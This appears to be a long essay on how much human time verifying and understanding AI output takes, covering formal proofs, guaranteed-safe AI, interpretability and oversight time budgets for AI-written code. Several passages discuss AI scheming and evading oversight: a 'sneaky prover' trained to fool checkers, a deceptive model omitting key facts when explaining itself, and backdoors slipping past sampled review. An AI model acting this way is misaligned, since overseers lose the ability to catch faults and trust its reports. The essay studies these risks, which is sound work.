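Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that mathematicians had changed what they meant by a proof. Proofs had always been *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could look one over from beginning to end and be convinced. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon whose results were so reliable that Martian mathematicians accepted "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. He thought appeals to a computer had the same logical form. We may have better evidence that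 computers are reliable than the Martians had for Simon, but it comes from experience, as in physics.

Tymoczko used "surveyable" to mean surveyable in practice. At a million operations a second, 1,000 hours of computing is 3.6 trillion operations. A person who did one every ten seconds would need five million working years. A person with unlimited time could finish, so the proof is surveyable in principle, though strict finitists would accept Tymoczko's use of the word.

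Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how we come to know that something is a proof, not what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and therefore on evidence that whoever did them was careful. History partly supports them. A student who checked about 40 percent of one part of the four-colour proof done by hand found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant checked in full, including the part done by computer. Nobody can survey that version either, but doubters now need to examine only the statement and the checker.

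Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a similar complaint about software in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, as colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. They thought proofs that programs are correct were too long and dull to go through this process. In their example, a programmer feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They saw little reason for the programmer to feel reassured.

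Edsger Dijkstra attacked an early version of the paper in a note called "On a Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages". He wanted programmers to develop each program together with a short proof. Three decades later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accepted in *Social Processes, Program Verification and All That* that proof is a social activity, but argued that machine checking can support it.

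A small checker that thousands of people use gives better grounds for confidence in a 20,000-line proof than a tired reader would, so De Millo and his colleagues were wrong that somebody has to read the proof. But their account of social trust fits definitions and specifications very well. People could certify the Riemann proof in a day because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. Few people have had time to vet the AI-written definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.

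James Fetzer raised a different objection in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). He argued that a proof is about a program as a mathematical object, but a running program is a physical process, and no proof can guarantee how a machine will behave. Several computer scientists replied angrily that nobody had ever claimed otherwise. They had a point, but people who hear that software is "proven correct" may well think the claim covers the machine.

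### From seL4 to Signal

The best-known test of all this is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. It is unrelated to Lean's kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that its 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as a specification of about 4,900 lines describes. The proof was around 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, of which roughly nine went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The work uncovered well over 100 bugs in the code.

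The team assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the processor all worked correctly. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program, so it no longer relied on the compiler, but it still relied on the processor. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that recover secrets from the traces processors leave when they predict which instructions will come next. The seL4 proofs could not rule out such attacks because their model of the processor did not include this prediction.

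AI systems have since made long proofs much faster to produce. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to prove security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages for the Signal app. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year over 20 person-years, and at that rate the Signal proof would have taken 650 person-years. It took four weeks, according to a news report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, give a lower count of over three million lines, which would still have taken 300 person-years. The comparison is only rough, because AI-written proofs may well be wordier.

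The part that people have to check has also grown. The Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of what the processor's instructions do.

| | Lines | One reading at ten seconds a line | Who has to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 proof | 200,000 | 556 hours | A machine |
| seL4 specification | 4,900 | 14 hours | People |
| Signal proof | 6.5 million | 9 working years | A machine |
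| Signal specifications and processor model | 26,000 | 72 hours | People |

Ten seconds is too little time to read a line of specification, because one wrong symbol can make the theorem worthless. At a minute a line, the 26,000 lines would take one person 433 hours, or nearly 11 weeks, which is longer than the whole project. Three people could do it in four weeks, though none of them would have read everything. Engineers can at least test a description of a processor against a real processor and reuse the description to verify other programs.

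The researchers also tried the method on older versions of Signal with known flaws. It identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified, according to the report Schneier quotes. This is an easy and useful test of a specification, because the flawed versions would have passed one as empty as the bank's. The test can't reveal a gap that nobody has thought of. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof also covers only a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal.

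Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that, now that proofs are easy to produce, the bottleneck is writing specifications and choosing models. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they would benefit if customers agreed, but the figures for Signal support their conclusion.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

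1. People write a specification of what a system must and must not do.
2. A powerful AI produces a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. It might first turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to reason about.
3. A small, simple checker confirms the proof, so nobody has to understand the program, the proof or the AI that wrote them.
4. Secure hardware refuses to run any program without a checked proof.
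5. However intelligent a system is, it cannot do what a theorem shows to be impossible, so it stays within the specification.

The third step is very attractive because it takes a machine almost no time and works even if the AI is trying to deceive us. In the first step, people must write and check the specification themselves, and nobody knows how long it would be if it had to rule out every way of seriously harming people. The last step also depends on the hardware and the world behaving as the proof assumes.

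*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into three parts, and "checkable" means something different for one of them, the verifier, than for the other two.

| Part | What it provides | What "checkable" means |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world | People can compare it with the world before the system goes into use |
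| Safety specification | A definition of which effects are acceptable | People can read it and agree that it rules out the harms they care about |
| Verifier | A proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not | A machine can check it |

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's blood. At a steady rate of r milligrams an hour, the concentration rises towards r/c, where c is the number of litres of blood the patient clears of the drug each hour. The specification requires that the concentration never exceed 10 milligrams per litre. If every patient in the world model clears at least 2 litres an hour, a verifier can prove that any rate up to 20 milligrams an hour is safe. At 20 milligrams an hour, a patient with failing kidneys who clears only 1 litre an hour could reach 20 milligrams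 per litre, and the proof would still be correct.

Andrew Dickson's "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024) concentrates on the world model. He accepts that formal verification works for some software, but argues that nobody has models of bodies, societies or ecosystems good enough to support strong guarantees about the most serious threats from AI. Even with perfect models, he argues, people couldn't measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Someone would also have to keep inspecting each physical machine to make sure it still matched the one in the proof. He does not expect AI to solve these problems until it is already powerful enough to be dangerous. This last claim is about the time available, and the others would matter less if people had a century to build the models.

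Omohundro replied that engineers can't prevent every physical failure, but they can limit how likely failures are and how much damage they do. A world model also doesn't have to be exact. It can be deliberately pessimistic, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for models that give a range of possible outcomes. In the pump example, the engineers could assume that patients clear as little as half a litre an hour and limit the rate to 5 milligrams an hour. The patient with failing kidneys would then be safe at 5 milligrams per litre. But a patient who clears 2 litres an hour would never get above 2.5 milligrams per litre, which may be too little to treat the illness. A pessimistic model saves people the time of measuring each patient, but it makes the system less useful.

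This reply works best where a crude model is enough, as it may be for a pump, a lock or a messaging program. It is much less convincing for a system that can talk to millions of people, because a pessimistic model of what people might do after a conversation would rule out nearly everything. The Signal proof doesn't refute Dickson either, because it shows that AI can write very long proofs about software, which he had not denied. Software also runs on a processor, which comes with a manual that describes what each instruction does.

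### Shorter proofs from better understanding

A proof about a neural network can be too long even for a machine to check. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models. In the main experiment, each network had to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate a network is by trying them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which no computer could try.

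A proof can instead use what researchers have learned about the circuits inside the network. These networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. The proof can therefore group inputs by their largest number, the largest of the others and the number in the final position. That gives at most 64³ groups, or about 262,000, and the proof only needs to bound the worst case in each.

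Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Trying every input established an accuracy of about 99.9 percent. A proof that divided the inputs into 64³ groups guaranteed about 95 percent, a somewhat shorter one just over 80 percent, and some of the shortest less than half. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate understanding gave better guarantees.

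Researchers can test an explanation of a network by basing a proof on it. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof will guarantee less than the network achieves. A machine works out the guarantee, so the person who wrote the explanation can be overconfident without doing any harm.

The main obstacle was noise, the small error that remains when researchers replace part of a network with a simple description. This error often has no pattern that can be described briefly. Researchers then have to assume that all these errors push the answer in the worst direction, and the errors add up from one part of the network to the next. A large language model has many more layers than these networks, so the proof might guarantee nothing useful about it.

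Even a guarantee of 95 percent accuracy allows about 840,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the computing it requires, so a shorter proof saves computing time, but a person may take longer to acquire the understanding behind it.

### Certain in three days, understood in weeks

The mathematics of late 2026 gives some idea of how long people take to understand a result that a machine has already certified. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made a conjecture about polynomials that implies quantum computers cannot, on most random inputs, answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the input than ordinary computers need. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's AI system had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it.

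Four researchers then set out to understand the proof. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August. They read the full proof, sent comments to PSI and wrote a shorter exposition for experts, which was available by 8 November. Nobody has published how many hours this took. Since they began after their August paper, it took three months at most. Aaronson had known about the result for several weeks by then, according to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), so it seems likely that the work took weeks. If all four had worked on it full time for six weeks, that would be 960 hours.

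These readers were among the best prepared in the world. Aaronson, who had helped pose the conjecture, wrote that he was no longer an expert on it and had not yet understood the proof. He believed the proof because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had understood it.

Other proofs will take longer. OpenAI's October release included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first-evening impressions of Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper presenting the proof impossible to read without AI help, and had to ask a model to piece together basic claims scattered throughout the text. When the results came out, humans appeared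 to understand almost none of them yet. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas in the Riemann proof for themselves.

Conference organisers have started to ask for understanding separately from proof. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Every submission to its 2027 meeting needs a video in which at least one human author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* set the length at about 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to prepare slides, but an author must give the talk and be visible, and the explanation should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

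The rule sets a time limit for the authors' understanding, and it takes up fairly little of reviewers' time. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, whose videos would last between 555 and about 830 hours in total. The 99 members of the programme committee would each have six to eight hours to watch if they divided up the videos, but they do not have to watch any. A talk is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because an author could rehearse an AI-written script. The organisers were worried about authors who cannot answer basic questions, and nobody can question a recording. Authors whose papers are accepted can expect questions in person in Atlanta in June 2027.

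## Can AI help make understanding cheaper?

Dana Moshkovitz could not read the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture unaided, so she asked an AI model to piece its claims together. The main reply to worries about time is that help like this can shorten the hours that understanding takes. AI can also teach, explain, summarise and point to what matters, as it does in a debate.

A good explanation helps a person understand something faster, but a persuasive wrong one only leads her to approve it faster, and she may not realize that she hasn't understood it.

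### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best evidence that AI can teach experts something new comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that the program uses and people do not, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

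1. AlphaZero plays out many continuations before it chooses a move. The researchers recorded its internal activity along the line it preferred (z⁺) and along worse lines that it rejected (z⁻).
2. They searched for a direction v in that activity, with few non-zero entries, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t. They treated each such direction as a concept that might explain the choice.
3. They used example positions to teach the concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and checked whether it then did better on new positions.
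4. They kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.
5. They turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for the grandmasters.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still come out ahead.

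Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
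| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but the sample was very small and no comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without the teaching. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant. A cruder test gives weaker evidence. If the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in 18. The first round may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general, though Schut and colleagues think players this experienced do that anyway.

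The players had a fixed amount of time to learn, but the main text does not give it in hours. If each puzzle took 15 minutes in each round, three concepts would take a grandmaster nine hours. Schut and colleagues think unlimited time might have produced deeper insights. The players still missed more than half of the new puzzles, and some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

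They were also exceptional students, all among the best chess players in the world. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The concepts were also heavily selected. The filter for teachable concepts removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the filter for new ones removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving fewer than two in a hundred. Many of the rejected concepts may have been familiar or useless, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

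### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems. They call a solution *legible* if its reasoning is clear and easy to check.

They first trained a model only for correctness. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible, even when the answers were right. People judging the solutions were slower and made more mistakes.

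The researchers then trained two models against each other in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, plays two roles. In its helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The researchers train the verifier again with the new solutions included, so that it learns to catch the latest tricks.

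In the ideal case, which real models only approach, the helpful prover is always right, the verifier always accepts its solutions, and no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to judge. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution, without paper or a calculator, and collected 15,983 judgements, at most about 200 hours of work. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often.

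This is evidence that the training made solutions easier to check, because the judges saw a balanced mix of right and wrong ones. If the training had only made the solutions more persuasive, the judges would have accepted more of the wrong ones.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They think developers could reduce it by letting one model solve the problem by any method and having a second write up the solution for people. The write-up would help someone check the answer, but it would reveal little about how the first model reached it. As leading models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, readable solutions may increasingly have to be separate documents anyway.

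The method also needs problems with known answers, since otherwise nobody can tell which solutions to reward. It worked when the verifier used between about 60 and 1,000 times less training compute than the prover. When the verifier used 10,000 times less, or the same amount, the solutions were hard to read. The main human test did not include the sneaky prover's solutions. In a pilot with ten people, judges got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have affected the result. If the effect is real, the same training that makes honest work easier to check also produces a model that is better at fooling people.

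### Explaining a network

AI models can also help explain neural networks. In "Language models can explain neurons in language models" (2023), Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages that made a neuron in an older model fire, and asked it for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on other text, and the researchers compared its predictions with the neuron's real activity.

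The older model had 307,200 neurons. A person who spent 20 minutes on each would need about 51 working years to explain them all. GPT-4 wrote the explanations instead, and the comparison showed which ones to distrust, which at the time was most of them. A person still has to read the good explanations and work out how the neurons combine.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the model explain itself in conversation. The model would keep track of what the person knows and where she is confused, and offer explanations she had not thought to ask for. This could save a lot of time, because experts and beginners need different explanations and neither would have to read the other's.

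The proposal relies on the model's cooperation, a weakness that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A deceptive model could leave out whatever matters most, so for high-stakes safety work they recommend methods that examine the network directly. Even an honest model may not know why it behaves as it does. Claude, for example, said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, when it had actually used a different method.

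*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that what a person learns depends on the questions she asks. Two engineers could question the same model for an hour and come away with different accounts, and a third would find it hard to repeat either conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model for a written report at the end, which would give reviewers a shared document, though one written by the model itself.

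Kim and colleagues also imagine researchers altering a model's internal activity while asking it to explain what has changed. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers had made themselves. These examples are hypothetical, so we do not yet know how much time talking to the model would save or how often it would mislead people.

### Summaries and AI reviewers

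Software teams already rely on AI to tell them what other AI systems have done. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who says that staff have "really no choice" but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output. He thinks people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

At ten seconds a line, reading a 2,000-line change takes over five and a half hours, while reading a 250-word summary takes a minute. But the summary saves time by leaving things out. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that people can take in only so much before an explanation overwhelms them. As models grow, an explanation of the same length has to leave out more.

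Sarkar thinks short explanations can still be useful. An employee who says she was late because her bus was cancelled has explained enough, because the listener knows what kind of answer he wants and what usually makes people late. But a reviewer who asks whether a change is safe may not know which details matter, so she relies on the AI that wrote the summary to choose them.

An AI reviewer also looks for faults. Adding more copies of the same model helps little because they tend to miss the same faults. A team that has stopped reading the code would see many approvals and no sign of the faults the copies missed.

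### Who checks the explanation?

If an explanation comes from an AI, someone has to check it. If another AI does the checking, someone has to check that AI's report, and so on. Adding more AI systems does not end this regress unless people can trust one of them for a reason that does not depend on what another AI reports.

Sometimes a person can check the important part directly. When an AI points to a line of code and says that a certain input will make the program reveal the password, an engineer can try the input and find out whether the claim is true, even if the AI is dishonest. Similarly, people have good reason to trust a proof checker whoever wrote the proof.

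Testing people's predictions can also end the regress. Kim and colleagues suggest testing what a person has learned about a model by asking her to predict its behaviour in new cases. The grandmasters took this kind of test when they had to find AlphaZero's move in positions they had not studied. If an explanation helps people predict correctly, they have evidence for it that does not depend on the explainer.

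However, the evidence covers only cases like the ones in the test. An engineer who correctly predicts a model's responses to 100 random prompts still has a 90 percent chance of not seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000. A mistaken explanation can also predict well. Sarkar gives the example of astronomy based on epicycles, which accurately predicted the planets' movements for centuries while placing the Earth at the centre.

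Spot checks are another way to stop. Suppose an AI writes 100,000 summaries of code changes. A team chooses 299 at random, compares each with the code and finds no serious errors. The team can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than one percent of all the summaries are seriously wrong. At 30 minutes a check, this takes about 150 hours, and it would take no longer for a million summaries.

Even if fewer than one percent of the 100,000 summaries are bad, that could still be several hundred. That may be acceptable if each one wastes an afternoon, but not if a single one could hide a backdoor. The team also has to be able to recognise a bad summary in 30 minutes, and if the code is very hard to understand, they face the original problem again.

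The regress is hardest to stop when the AI reports that it found nothing, as with the lawyer's contract, or that the details it left out do not matter, because people then have no specific line to inspect or prediction to test.

### Finishing the work without learning from it

Even honest and accurate help can leave people understanding less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library.

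The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. This is about 15 percent of the marks, though the paper reports 17 percent. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which probably taught them how to find mistakes, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code also need.

The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their exchanges with the assistant. But everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

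Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
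| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups in the first and last rows of the table both let the AI write the code, and both ended up with programs they could submit. The people in the last row spent four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as well. There were only two of them, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so they may have been more curious or able. Still, the table suggests that AI can help people learn if they use it to understand the work as well as to finish it.

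The experiment lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, which could only chat. Today's coding agents need fewer instructions, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to harm learning more, because people learn from working out what to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study, found that newer learners practise differently, in a way consistent with using AI, but it could not show that AI was the cause.

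### Less time to understand, or less time to approve?

In the studies that show real gains in understanding or checking, the AI made people's work easier, but they still had to do some of it themselves. The grandmasters tried each puzzle before they saw AlphaZero's answer. Kirchner and colleagues' judges had to decide whether each solution was right, and the programmers who learned most from the AI asked it questions until they understood the code. When people let the AI do all the work, they saved time mainly because they stopped trying to understand.

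Suppose a reviewer used to spend 30 minutes on each change and now spends five, with the help of a summary. She may understand the changes as well as before, or she may have stopped checking them. A company that records only how quickly its staff approve changes will not be able to tell which has happened.

The company could find out by giving her changes with known faults, or by asking her to explain a change without the AI's help. Bodkin and colleagues propose a version of the second test called *comprehension audits*, which resemble the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it. If those people could not explain the work, development that depends on it would stop.

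No single person would have to explain everything, as long as the team as a whole could. This is a realistic standard for large projects, but auditors would also have to ask how the parts fit together if they wanted to catch a fault like the one in the password example.

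## How can a safety argument state its time budget?

A company could truthfully claim that humans review its AI's code if one engineer read a few lines of it each week. Anyone deciding whether to trust the code would also need to know who the reviewers are, how long they have and how much of the code they read.

It also matters whether the review requires any understanding. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that someone who only has to approve or reject an AI agent's work can do so without understanding it. Several coding agents, for example, ask users to approve commands they can't realistically assess in the time available.

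### Eight things to state

According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), how much understanding is enough depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and why. A time budget also specifies the hours, the amount of work and the mistakes that people will accept. A safety argument that relies on human understanding could state all of this in eight entries.

| Field | What the argument should state |
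|---|---|
| Understanding | What people must understand, and whether they must follow each step, know that the result is correct, know why it is correct or predict what the system will do |
| People | Who they are, and what training and experience they have |
| Time | The person-hours they can spend, and the calendar time before somebody has to decide |
| Amount | How many items there are, what share people examine and how they choose it |
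| Help | Which tools and AI systems people may use, and how they check them |
| Errors | How often people may miss a serious fault, and how the company measured this |
| Deception | Whether the author of the material, human or AI, may be trying to mislead |
| Deadline | What happens to items that nobody has examined when time runs out |

The entry for time should count only the hours in which people can concentrate on the review. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how someone using an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, checking its accuracy and foreseeing what might go wrong. An engineer who works 40 hours a week may have only 20 for careful reading.

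The entry for the deadline determines whether the other entries stay accurate when the company is busy. If changes go into use at the deadline even when nobody has examined them, the share that people review falls whenever the AI produces more. If they wait for review, the share stays the same but the work slows down.

### Rewriting "humans review the AI's code"

Suppose the company's AI agents work on payment software. With all eight entries filled in, its claim might read like this:

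> Our AI agents submit up to 10,000 changes a week, and any beyond that wait until the following week. After the agents have submitted the changes, a program picks 2,000 at random. Fifty engineers, who have each worked on this software for at least two years, review them. Each engineer spends 20 hours a week on reviews, or half an hour per change, and has three working days to finish each one. By then she must be able to explain, without AI help, what the change does and which other parts of the software it affects. She may read an AI-written summary first. Every three months, other engineers compare 300 of these summaries with the code. In tests with planted faults, our reviewers found 70 percent of the serious ones, and we accept that they will miss the rest. The planted faults were ordinary mistakes, so we do not know how many faults our reviewers would find if an agent tried to hide them.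 The selected changes stay out of use until an engineer approves them. The other 8,000 go into use after automatic tests, and no person reads them.

The last sentence would surprise most people who had heard only the original claim. The company might not want to publish it, but an outsider could then ask whether half an hour is long enough for a change to the encryption code. Comparing the summaries, at half an hour each, also takes another 150 hours every three months, and the outsider could ask who has time to do it.

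### What 1,000 hours of review can catch

The hours a review needs are

hours = items × share reviewed × hours per item.

Reviewing every change in the example would take 10,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 5,000 hours a week. The engineers have 1,000 hours, so they can review 1,000 / 5,000, or 20 percent, of the changes.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. If every change to the payment software needs a review, the gap is 4,000 hours a week. It would grow by 500 hours for every 1,000 additional changes the agents made.

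Suppose one of this week's changes contains a serious fault. The program has a 20 percent chance of picking that change, and the engineer then has a 70 percent chance of spotting the fault, so the team has a 14 percent chance of catching it. If k changes contain serious faults and the team's chances of catching each are independent, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.86ᵏ.

| Bad changes in a week | Chance of catching at least one | Average number missed |
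|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 53% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 78% | 8.6 |
| 20 | 95% | 17.2 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 43 |

If the agents make 20 bad changes in a week, the team will almost certainly learn that something is wrong with them. It can stop the agents and search for more faults, but by then about 17 of the bad changes will usually have got past the review. Random checks therefore support a claim such as "our agents rarely write insecure code", but give little support to the claim that no agent has ever planted a backdoor, because a single backdoor would get past the review 86 percent of the time.

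Reading every change would not support the stronger claim either, because the engineers miss 30 percent of the faults in the changes they review. If three engineers reviewed every change and made independent mistakes, at least one of them would spot a given fault 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.3³). That would take 15,000 hours a week, or 750 engineers instead of 50.

The 95 percent figure also assumes that the engineers' misses are independent. Suppose instead that all 20 bad changes contain the same kind of fault, with a 70 percent chance that all the engineers can recognise it and a 30 percent chance that none can. An engineer still spots a fault 70 percent of the time on average, but the chance of catching at least one of the 20 drops to 69 percent. Misses could easily be linked in this way if one AI model wrote all 20 changes and the engineers had the same training.

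A company can measure the 70 percent in several ways, and Bodkin and colleagues describe two that Chan and colleagues suggested. In *oversight red-teaming*, a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether its oversight catches the attempt. In an *oversight effectiveness retrospective*, it examines known faults to find out who reviewed them and how long they took to discover. The retrospective is cheaper, but it overstates how well reviewers perform because it can't count the faults that are still undiscovered.

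### Google DeepMind's "default oversight"

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. One part of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.
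2. The AI will work under comparable oversight.
3. So a misaligned AI would have to be as good at acting covertly as the most skilled people.
4. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro is not.

The second step assumes a time budget without stating one. Suppose a colleague spends two hours a week checking an employee's work, and an AI agent produces ten times as much work as the employee. Overseeing the agent equally carefully would take 20 hours a week, and overseeing 1,000 agents would take 20,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 500 people. Google DeepMind may have had enough people to oversee the agents it planned to run, but readers couldn't tell from the safety case.

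*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside researchers found no description of who would review the AI's work, who could approve it, how fast anyone could intervene or how to shut the system down. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

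How fast people intervene can matter as much as how many hours they spend on review. The reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which installed faulty code in August 2012. Within 45 minutes the code had sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost over 460 million dollars, or about ten million a minute. At that rate, the firm would have lost about 300 million dollars while an engineer spent half an hour working out what was happening.

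Google DeepMind had anticipated part of this criticism. It listed among the safety case's weaknesses that an AI might work much faster than people and that companies might oversee it less closely to save money. The reviewers could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. This matters because a research paper can reasonably leave staffing to others, while anyone deciding on a release has to address it.

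The tests in the safety case are also relevant to the entry for deception. In one test, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without the people noticing. If a model behaved like this, an error rate the company measured on honest work would be a poor guide to that model's work.

The outside review is a good example of a stated time budget. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total, and had little contact with Google DeepMind. The safety case was meant to cover only the model's immediate successors within four months, so a three-month review that began on the day of publication would have left one month in which the result was still useful. The actual review is dated April 2026, eleven months after the safety case. A company that wants outsiders to check its argument before a release has to budget for their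 calendar time as well as its own.

### How comprehension audits work

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose test whether people understand their work, instead of stating how long they have to understand it.

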